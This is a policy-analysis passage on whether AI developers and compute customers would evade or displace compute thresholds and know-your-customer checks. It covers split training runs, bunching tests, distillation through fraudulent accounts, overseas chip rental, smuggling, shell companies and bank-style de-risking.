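Distance alone wouldn't prevent a developer from splitting a training run. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a single run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That plan is for a company that wants more electricity than one site can supply and has no need to hide. A developer hiding its run would have to rent from outside providers and keep its name off most of the contracts.

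### What a developer would gain

How much extra compute structuring takes depends on how the developer splits the run. Running the parts in sequence needs hardly any, according to Seferis and Fist, because only the logistics change. Running them at the same time with little communication between them makes training less efficient. Epoch AI cites research in which spreading a run over eight groups of chips had the same effect as cutting its compute by a factor of 1.5. A developer would have to spend about $50 million more to make up for that loss on a run that would otherwise cost $100 million, which is roughly the figure Seferis and Fist give for a leading model.

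A well-known developer would gain little from splitting its workloads if the threshold triggers only reports and safety tests. No developer is likely to spend $50 million just to avoid paperwork. A well-known one could also be caught, because people will notice how capable the model is once it is on sale, and any of the company's engineers could tell a regulator how it was trained.

The gain from splitting workloads is far larger for a customer that expects a provider or government to refuse it compute altogether. Setting up front companies has a fixed cost, as smuggling does in Yang's model, so it should attract customers who stand to lose an entire training run. Splitting may therefore be rare among compute customers overall but common among those the regulator most wants to find. Heim and colleagues expect the incentive to grow as models become more profitable and more useful to criminals.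 Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely developers are to try it.

Developers currently have little reason to split a training run to avoid the EU or Californian thresholds. Both apply to a model's total training compute, so splitting the run does not remove the legal duty. A dishonest developer could also report a lower total, because no provider checks the figure. Such a developer would have more reason to split runs if providers began measuring compute. Similarly, truckers had no use for a device that falsified records until the law required them to have a logging device.

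The US export rule of November 2026 is different, because its threshold applies to each data centre's capacity. A Chinese company could try to rent a little capacity from each of several data centres. Counting linked data centres as one should make this harder, but only if someone finds out that they are sharing work.

### How to test for structuring

A regulator could look for an unusual number of workloads just below a threshold. If the threshold had no effect, the number of workloads should change smoothly with size. Economists call a cluster at such a point bunching, and they measure it as

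excess = workloads just below the threshold − number expected from the sizes around it

Suppose the trend at other sizes implies 40 workloads between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, but providers record 60. The excess of 20 would be strong evidence that customers were responding to the 10²⁶ threshold, because chance alone would typically move the count by about six in either direction. A shortage of workloads just above the threshold would strengthen that evidence.

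A developer might legally avoid the extra duties by training a slightly smaller model, which would also add to the excess of workloads just below the reporting threshold. To identify split workloads, the regulator would have to check whether a customer with a workload just below the threshold had others that continued from it or exchanged data with it.

A change in the threshold would be a better test, because any clustering the threshold had caused should move with it. Yang's customs study used such a change, when the Philippines lowered its threshold for inspections.

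A bunching test would miss a developer that split a workload into many small parts. The ten workloads in the example each use 12 percent of the threshold, far below the range the regulator would be watching. The regulator would do better to also look for groups of similar workloads among customers that share owners, addresses or payment details.

No published study appears to have found an excess of workloads or models just below a compute threshold, but this is weak evidence because there have been so few large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates of about 30 public models above 10²⁵ operations in April 2025, two of them above 10²⁶. If the other 28 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, fewer than three would fall between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Researchers would need to find about seven there to rule out chance with any confidence. The paper's median forecasts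 for the end of 2028 imply about 84 models between the two thresholds. If those were spread the same way, about eight would fall in that range, and researchers would need to find about 14.

Outsiders also have to estimate how much compute most developers used, and a 25 percent error could move a model across the whole range. Providers' billing records would be more precise and cover many more workloads, but the regulator would first need the power to collect them.

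## Would developers shift to work that compute records miss?

A truck driver who speeds to make up for lost hours can still keep an accurate log. An AI developer could likewise report its training compute honestly and still get the capability it wants by using a more efficient training method, training on another model's answers, building on a model someone else has released, or letting its model compute for longer on each question. Developers already do all four, mainly to save money, so the growth of these methods is poor evidence that they are reacting to regulation. The best place to look for a reaction is China, where US export controls limit the supply of advanced chips.

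### More efficient training

Researchers measure efficiency by the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that this amount halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer who needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a model today could train an equally capable one below a 10²⁶ threshold a little over two months from now. After 27 months, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations. The plausible range is 5 to 14 months per halving, so that tenfold saving could take from 17 months to almost four years.

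The average may overstate what a small developer gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the improvement to the transformer, the design behind current language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with compute. It concludes that progress for small models has been much slower than people assumed. A developer trying to stay far below a threshold would therefore benefit less than one just above it.

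### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate answers collected from a strong "teacher" model. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tested this in its 2025 paper on R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples generated with R1, and the student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a US school mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by large-scale trial and error.

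Counting the compute used for distillation hardly captures its value. Suppose a developer collects 150 million answers of 2,000 tokens each, or 3 × 10¹¹ tokens, from a teacher with 100 billion parameters. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training. If the student is as large as the teacher, the totals are

generating the answers = 2 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² operations

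training the student = 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²³ operations

Together they come to about 2 percent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Answers ten times as long would bring the total to only a quarter of the threshold. The student benefits from the much larger run that trained the teacher, but that run counts toward the other company's total.

If the student model's developer buys the teacher model's answers through an ordinary account, it doesn't rent the chips that generate them, so a compute provider would record that work as the teacher's owner serving its users.

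### Building on a released model

Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further. Muennighoff and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) did this with a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used only 1,000 examples, with reasoning taken from a Google model, and training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. On a test of only 30 competition problems, the number the model solved rose from 8 to 15.

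The extra training took about seven chip-hours, or 10¹⁹ operations. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train the original model, about 350,000 times as much. A reporting threshold low enough to cover a job that small would also cover almost every other customer, which would make it unworkable.

The extra training probably drew out abilities the original model already had, so modifying a weak model with little compute is unlikely to produce a leading one. How much this route matters therefore depends on how good the best open-weight models are.

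### More compute for each answer

Developers can also improve results after training by letting a model produce more reasoning before it answers. When Muennighoff and colleagues made their model keep reasoning when it would have stopped, its score rose from 50 to 57 percent. Snell and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that extra compute at this stage let a small model outperform one 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model could sometimes solve without it.

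The developer pays the extra cost with every answer. Suppose a smaller training run saves 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, but each answer then needs another 1.5 × 10¹⁵. The saving lasts for

1.5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 1.5 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ answers

A service with a billion users would use it up after giving each one 100 answers. A group that wanted the model for its own purposes, such as hacking, might never come close to using it up. So longer reasoning is a poor substitute for training in a mass-market product, but a much better one for a user with a few valuable questions.

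A provider that monitors usage would still record these chips, but it would see a model answering questions, and that work would not count toward a threshold for training compute.

### What the EU includes in the total

The EU AI Act's explanatory text says that total training compute should include generating synthetic data (training examples produced by a model) and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), as well as the main training run. A developer that distils one of its own models, by training a new model on its answers, should therefore count the compute used to generate those answers. If the answers come from another company's model, the developer usually doesn't know how much compute that took.

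The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set a separate rule of thumb for companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the company can't find out the original amount, the cutoff is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The modification by Muennighoff and colleagues would have needed over 100,000 times as much compute to reach a third of the original's.

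| Route | What the EU count captures | What a compute provider could record |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training | The whole run, which is now smaller | The whole run |
| Distilling another company's model | The student's training and, in principle, the generation of the answers | The student's training |
| Modifying an open-weight model | New duties only above a third of the original compute | The extra training, often too small to notice |
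| More compute for each answer | Nothing once the model is in use | Chip use, as part of serving users |

The one-third rule spares thousands of small firms from filing reports on trivial changes. It is based on the assumption that modifications using more compute generally matter more, and the 26-minute example suggests that this can be badly wrong.

### Saving money or avoiding a rule?

The freight boom of 2018 made it hard to tell whether truckers sped because of ELDs or because loads paid well. Ordinary cost-cutting by AI developers is similarly hard to distinguish from avoidance of compute monitoring. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It attributed the drop to OpenAI being able to improve its models faster by spending more on the later stages of training. A regulator watching only the total might have suspected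 avoidance.

A better sign of avoidance would be a developer choosing a method that costs more overall but reduces its recorded compute. Suppose a developer could train a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for $120 million, or get the same results from 9 × 10²⁵ operations and extra computing at run time for $140 million. If it only wanted to save money, it would choose the larger run. If several developers chose the smaller one soon after a 10²⁶ threshold took effect, while developers far below the threshold kept their old methods, the threshold would be the likely reason. Internal emails or testimony from engineers could establish the motive more directly.

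There appears to be no record of a developer changing its training methods to stay below a legal threshold. The laws are new and impose only light duties, so the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of how developers would react to stricter laws.

The evidence that developers react to limits on chips is firmer. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, reports that the H800 could exchange data with other chips in the same server at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the unrestricted version. The engineers therefore avoided a common way of dividing a model's calculations among chips, which needs very fast connections, and arranged the model to reduce traffic between servers.

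DeepSeek's change of method in response to a restriction is documented, but that restriction made its hardware worse. A reporting threshold leaves chips as fast as before and only adds duties for developers who use a lot of them. DeepSeek's response therefore supports the idea that developers adapt, but we can't infer from it how many would redesign a model to avoid a report.

### Distillation through false accounts

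Anthropic, a US company, doesn't offer its Claude models commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of getting access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions.

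The laboratories reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Any single request could look harmless, so Anthropic searched for near-identical requests from many accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The numbers were far higher in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories. It gave counts for five of them:

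| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million, almost twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection, and the two reports cover different laboratories and periods. The counts also include work such as grading other models' answers and cleaning training data, so they do not measure how many examples each student model learned from.

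Alibaba's distillation campaign against Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic had told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026).

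According to Anthropic, Moonshot also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and presented Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of similar forwarding. A company that does this avoids using its own compute to answer those requests and needs less of it for training.

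Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up when the model's safeguards hindered the work. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Yang found a similar shift among Philippine importers, who moved their goods to export processing zones when inspections tightened.

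Using false accounts is evasion, because the laboratories hid their identity. Using another company's model in place of one's own training compute is displacement, which doesn't require a false account. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges. Anthropic would have difficulty using identity checks to stop a sale between two outside companies. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can defeat this trade.

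### How the accused replied

None of the three laboratories named in February had responded when TechInformed reported the accusations. In June, Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former dean of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September report, and DeepSeek had not replied, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026).

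In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale, as Chow reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a leading model in 15 days would be a world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried the reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Kimi K3 came out. Five weeks is too short to train a leading model from scratch, but a laboratory could add distilled answers late in training. The timing also doesn't refute the charge that Moonshot had used earlier Claude models, and Anthropic's September report mainly concerns its Opus models.

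China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), saying they lacked "any actual evidence" and amounted to a double standard because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. If US companies did so, that would show that distillation is common in both countries, but it wouldn't answer the charge of using false accounts.

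Some outside researchers also saw no evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, as Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). They spoke in July, before Anthropic described the methods and counted the exchanges in its September report. Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, and it said in February that request data had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But it has not released the underlying logs, which would expose customers' data and its detection methods, so outsiders can't check each attribution.

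### Two readings of China's progress

The chip shortage may have made Chinese laboratories more inventive. DeepSeek's engineering supports this, and Shen reports that some researchers pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3. If so, a limit on compute would slow capability gains less than intended, since developers would learn to do more with fewer operations.

Anthropic argued in February that the Chinese laboratories' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities extracted from US models, and that observers were wrong to take those advances as proof that export controls had failed. It added that distillation on this scale also requires advanced chips, so the controls limit both direct training and copying.

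Neither Anthropic nor the Chinese ministry is neutral. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with these laboratories, and the ministry was defending Chinese companies. The two readings could also both be true, since a laboratory can design a more efficient model and then improve it with Claude's answers.

Anthropic's point about chips is weaker than it sounds, because a chip shortage that prevented a company from training a leading model might not prevent it from distilling one. In the earlier example, training a student model on 150 million answers took 1.8 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about five days. The laboratory would still need a good model to start from, and large-scale trial and error would take more computation.

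Nobody outside the laboratories knows how much of their progress came from distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither Anthropic's figures nor a September advisory from the National Security Agency measures how important distillation is to China's AI industry. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, but gives no figures for those experiments. A laboratory could measure the effect by training the same model with and without Claude's answers, though it would have little reason to publish the results.

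It is also unclear whether the export controls caused the distillation. Companies with plenty of chips, including Anthropic, distil their own models because it is cheap. The false accounts are a response to Anthropic's refusal to serve China and its ban on such copying, and they might exist without the controls. It would be better to compare the Chinese laboratories with others of similar size and budget in countries that can buy chips freely. If the Chinese laboratories relied on distillation much more, and increased it when the controls tightened, the controls would be a more convincing explanation.

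Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that, as of June, export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. The US rule of November 2026 doesn't appear to fill that gap, because it concerns access to computing capacity in data centres.

### Is a compute threshold still useful?

Sara Hooker, who then led a research laboratory at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds were short-sighted and likely to fail. In Hooker's view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Small models have repeatedly outperformed larger, older ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its total training compute.

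Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept many of these limits but defend thresholds as a first filter. Compute is easier to check than capability, so regulators can use it to pick out a few models to test, then base any strict requirements on the test results. They don't think the safeguards a developer must adopt should depend on compute alone.

They and Hooker disagree less than they seem to. Hooker's objections are strongest against a law that treats every model below a compute threshold as safe. A threshold used to choose which models to test first only has to pick out the most capable new models reasonably well. Thresholds have done this partly because the companies with the best methods have also tended to use the most compute.

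Models trained with less compute than the threshold could still be dangerous if they are distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers. Anthropic reports that a distilled model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or hacking capabilities even if the copied answers contain little about those subjects, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. A distilled model could therefore be nearly as dangerous as the original, with a fraction of the recorded compute.

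A compute threshold could still give regulators some warning. A model trained only to imitate another seldom surpasses it, so tests of a leading model also indicate what imitations trained with less compute might soon be able to do. But regulators couldn't use the threshold to identify who is making those imitations. For that, they would need information from the companies that sell access to the leading models, and perhaps tests of powerful open-weight models regardless of their training compute.

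## Would customers move to providers or countries outside the rules?

Some customers have already moved in response to export controls. Chinese companies that can't buy the most advanced US chips rent them in other countries, and prosecutors allege that smugglers have shipped large numbers of them into China. No government has yet required identity checks across the cloud industry, so how ordinary customers and small providers would respond to them is mostly a matter of prediction.

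### Renting restricted chips

In 2024 Reuters reviewed public tender documents and found that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted US technologies or cloud services in the previous year. According to Verdict, one of them, Shenzhen University, paid 199,804 yuan (about $28,000) to use Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which US rules barred from sale to China, through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The university went through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology. Three other entities named AWS and also used Chinese intermediaries, VOA reported. None of this broke US rules, which at the time restricted the export of chips but not access to them through the cloud. Amazon said it complied with all applicable US laws.

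The university's $28,000 purchase was tiny. If an H100 cost $3 an hour to rent, that money would buy about 9,300 chip-hours, enough for 1.3 × 10²² operations, which is little more than a thousandth of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the case as a reason for KYC checks, noting that it was discovered only because journalists searched procurement documents. Private companies don't publish such documents, so there could be many similar undiscovered cases. But checking only the largest customers, as Egan and Heim proposed, would have missed this one. The Commerce Department's broader 2024 proposal, which extended to foreign resellers, might have caught it. The case is a better argument for checking resellers than for checking frontier developers.

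Later cases were much larger. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data for an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the company had 2,400 chips and could have reached 10²⁵ operations in about four months. The rental appears to have been lawful at the time, but it would now be about three times the size at which the US export rule of November 2026 requires a licence. Data carried in on hard drives also doesn't show up in the network traffic that a provider meters.

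Kratsios, the White House science director, also alleged in July 2026 that Moonshot had trained its models on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand to get around export controls. The Chinese magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* on Wallstreetcn, explained that renting chips this way was mostly legal under the rules then in force. It listed three exceptions. Companies on a US blacklist needed permission, customers could not hide their real owners behind shell companies or give providers false documents, and nobody could ship the chips on to China. Unless one of these applied to Moonshot, the training would have been legal even if the allegation is true. This reading is somewhat uncertain because of the November rule's contested claims about earlier deals.

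People in the industry told Caijing that many Chinese AI companies now train their models abroad and run them at home, because training needs more computing power. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) had suggested the opposite pattern, in which Chinese developers might send many small jobs abroad to free their domestic chips for training. Both patterns get around a shortage of chips at home, but a regulator watching only for small jobs would miss the training that Caijing describes.

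*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) reports a New York Times analysis of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Companies with some Chinese ownership or with Chinese customers had built at least 29 of them, and ByteDance and Alibaba were among the users. The count doesn't show how much of the region's computing capacity serves Chinese customers. It could exaggerate their share, since a builder with one Chinese customer may rent most of its space to others, or it could miss Chinese customers who rent through intermediaries.

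Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from less than 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, according to figures that Caijing cites. Export controls are one possible reason, but demand for AI was rising everywhere in those years, and Johor is next to Singapore, where land is scarce. The hard drives are better evidence of displacement, because few companies would fly training data abroad by hand if they could rent the same chips at home. Renting chips abroad, like buying an older truck to avoid the ELD requirement, is a legal way to keep operating outside the rule.

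Customers also move before a rule takes effect. On 12 November 2026, a week before the export rule came into force, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Chinese companies were trying to reserve Nvidia chips abroad. They feared that a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive would lead to tighter controls. The report relied on three unnamed people, and some of the companies had only discussed the idea. Comparing December with early November would overstate the rule's effect, because the rush would have inflated the November figure.

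### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is illegal, so most of what is known about it comes from prosecutions. These are three of the larger recent cases:

| Accused | Alleged goods | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| A co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others | A substantial part of $2.5 billion of servers, sent to China through a company in Southeast Asia | Charged in the United States in March 2026; not convicted as of 12 November |
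| The owner of a California technology company | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested |
| Nine people in Taiwan, including an Nvidia manager | 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips | Charged in August 2026 |

The Super Micro details come from AsiaOne. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* describes the Californian case, and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) describes the Taiwanese case. The Taiwanese case involves perhaps 1,000 chips, if each server holds eight.

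The Super Micro case could be far bigger. $2.5 billion would buy about 8,300 eight-chip servers, or 67,000 chips, assuming each server costs $300,000. Prosecutors have not alleged that all of them went to China, and "a substantial portion" might mean 20,000 chips or 60,000.

The best-known estimate of the total comes from Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence consists of a few cases, press reports and traders' claims. Traders may exaggerate to attract buyers, and the most careful smugglers leave no trace. If 140,000 is about right and the chips were as fast as H100s, together they could perform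 10²⁶ operations in three weeks. But they would be scattered among many buyers, few of whom could train a leading model.

Tighter rules on renting could increase smuggling. AsiaOne reports that traders in China had begun to stockpile restricted chips because buyers feared a crackdown. Yang's model of customs fraud predicts this kind of switch. The switch would also leave regulators with less information, because nobody outside China can count the operations of a smuggled chip in Shenzhen or cut off its user.

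Legal sales of chips such as the H200, which the United States has considered since January 2026, might reduce the demand for smuggling. The January 2026 rule caps a product's total shipments to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States. But legal sales don't help buyers who can't get a licence. AsiaOne reports that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. Procurement records revealed the purchase, as they had revealed one at Shenzhen University.

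### Companies that hide their owners

A shell company is legally registered but does little or no business of its own. It can have honest uses, such as holding a patent, but it can also rent or buy chips for someone a provider would turn away.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, describes four US federal cases involving shell companies and false paperwork. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) lists alleged methods including legitimate-looking companies, stopovers in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. These cases concern buying chips. There seems to be less public evidence on how often shell companies rent them, perhaps because customers could usually rent chips legally without a shell company.

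A front company weakens an identity check because its registration can be valid and its director's passport can match the director's face. The check fails only if the provider doesn't discover that the director takes orders from someone else. That is easier to hide when the chain of ownership runs through several countries, particularly if some of them keep their company registers private.

Egan and Heim's 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners can also miss people who own a customer indirectly. Suppose a person owns 40 percent of a holding company, which in turn owns half of the customer. Their indirect share is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, so a provider that looked only at shares wouldn't record them. Egan and Heim's definition also covers anyone with substantial control, but a provider usually can't tell from a register who has it. The provider has to ask who approves spending, who can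 dismiss the director and who will use the chips.

Influence over a company may come through loans or contracts instead of shares, and a check limited to shareholders would miss it. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). AsiaOne reports that an Alibaba subsidiary provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. Lending money is legal and doesn't prove control, and Megaspeed denies diverting chips illegally.

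Providers may also prefer not to investigate their customers too closely, because a customer that rents 5,000 chips at $3 an hour pays about $131 million a year. As with a dishonest ELD, neither party to the deal has a reason to report it. The November rule is meant to change this by threatening data centres with the loss of future chip supplies. That threat is serious for a company that depends on buying new chips, but only if the government has a good chance of finding out.

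### The cost to small providers

Some costs of customer checks are the same for providers of any size. Every provider needs software, staff who understand the law, and a way to report to the government. If these cost $1 million a year, they would take 10 percent of revenue from a provider that earns $10 million a year and 0.01 percent from one that earns $10 billion. Small providers might respond by raising their prices, selling to a larger rival, or refusing foreign customers.

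Evidence from banking suggests that the real difference would be smaller. The Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), which covered 11 US banks, found that complying with anti-money-laundering rules cost each of the three smallest about 2 percent of its operating expenses and each of the three largest less than 1 percent. Larger banks have more customers to check and more transactions to monitor, so much of the cost grows with the business. Eleven banks are too few to give a reliable average, but they show that small firms can spend a larger share of their expenses on compliance and stay in business.

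A high threshold would avoid most of this burden, because a provider with 500 chips can't host a frontier training run in a reasonable time. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had no such threshold for identity checks, and the department asked the industry what compliance would cost. Companies have a reason to give a high estimate, much as truckers had a reason to threaten to quit before the ELD mandate.

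In their December 2023 comment, a month before the proposal came out, Heim and Egan repeated their warning that customers might leave for less regulated countries, and added that global cloud companies might move their business to foreign entities. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, published as the public comment period closed, Allison and Triolo (2024) also expected trouble with allies. A group of French AI experts had already told President Emmanuel Macron that the American plans endangered privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Allison and Triolo thought that European politicians who wanted to favour domestic cloud companies would use such complaints.

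These predictions have not been tested because the proposal never became a rule. They are plausible for a customer who already has a reason to leave, such as a European hospital worried about US access to its data. For most others, filling in a form about who owns the company is a small nuisance compared with moving all their software to another cloud.

A customer could also avoid a provider's checks by buying its own chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 to buy or $3 an hour to rent. Buying becomes cheaper only after 10,000 hours of use, or about 14 months without a break, even before counting the building, electricity and staff. A developer that needs 10,000 chips for 90 days would pay about $65 million to rent them and $300 million to buy them. Few developers would spend the difference to avoid an identity check, though some of the largest already own their data centres for other reasons.

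The customers who care most about avoiding a check are also the ones regulators most want to identify. Suppose ten providers share 1,000 customers, of whom 20 are dangerous, so that about 2 percent of each provider's customers are dangerous. One provider then stops checking its customers. If 15 of the dangerous customers and 60 of the others end up there, a fifth of its customers are dangerous, compared with about 0.5 percent at the other nine. Judged by those nine alone, the checks would seem to have worked, although the total number of dangerous customers hadn't changed. A regulator that can reach the tenth provider would at least know where to look. If that provider is in a country that won't cooperate, the checks have mainly moved dangerous customers to a place where the regulator can't monitor them.

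### Customers that banks dropped

Banks have responded to KYC duties by refusing whole classes of customer (de-risking). For *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), the Government Accountability Office surveyed banks near the US border with Mexico, where many businesses handle a lot of cash. It estimated that 80 percent of them (plus or minus 11 percentage points) limited or did not offer accounts for customers they considered a high risk for money laundering, because those customers drew closer regulatory oversight. Banks may have blamed regulators for dropping customers who weren't profitable, but even the low end of the range is more than two-thirds.

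A bank doesn't need to think that most of these customers are criminals. It keeps a customer if

profit − cost of checking − (chance of a violation × penalty) > 0

Suppose a money-transfer shop earns its bank $4,000 a year and costs $1,500 a year to check. If the shop has a 1 percent chance a year of causing a $400,000 penalty, the expected penalty is $4,000 and the bank loses $1,500 a year by keeping the account. The bank would be better off closing the accounts of 100 such shops, although about 99 of them would not have caused a penalty that year.

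The same calculation gives a different result for a large compute customer. If the customer brings in $5 million of profit and costs $50,000 to check, a 1 percent chance of a $20 million penalty hardly matters. A provider would keep that customer and drop small foreign ones, such as a university laboratory or a start-up with a Chinese investor, whose business isn't worth the paperwork. That is nearly the opposite of what a regulator would want. A high threshold would help with this too, since small customers would need no check.

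Losing the right to import advanced chips is a much larger penalty than a fine, so the November rule may push data centres to refuse even big Chinese customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Some may find it simpler to have no Chinese customers. Anthropic already refuses to serve any company with majority Chinese ownership, regardless of how that company wants to use Anthropic's models.

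There is one early sign of a broader withdrawal. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reported on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had told partners in Southeast Asia it was temporarily suspending shipments. This might become de-risking if Nvidia decides that small orders from the region aren't worth the trouble. But exporters now need licences for five countries, four of them in Southeast Asia, so the suspension could also be a pause while Nvidia works out how to get those licences.

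### How far can customers go?

A customer who needs 10,000 of the best AI chips has far fewer providers to choose from than a bank customer has banks. The US export rule makes switching even less useful, because it applies to advanced US chips in any data centre outside the United States, whoever owns the building. A customer who moved from an American provider in Malaysia to a Malaysian one would still be using chips covered by the rule. The 2024 proposal covered only US providers and their resellers, so a customer could have avoided it by choosing a foreign cloud.

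Chinese companies can't easily avoid the rule by building their own data centres abroad, either. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even one based in another country. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, says the government confirmed this in May 2026. The November 2023 rule also makes it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced chips made abroad, which limits another way to avoid the restrictions.

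The cloud market is also concentrated. Allison and Triolo reported in 2024 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure. That figure includes websites, storage and other cloud services, so it is only a rough guide to who controls AI chips. Smaller companies that specialise in renting out those chips may have a larger share of that business than of the cloud market as a whole.

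Host countries have reasons to cooperate. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Such a statement is easy to make, though, and Singapore also wants to keep attracting data-centre investment.

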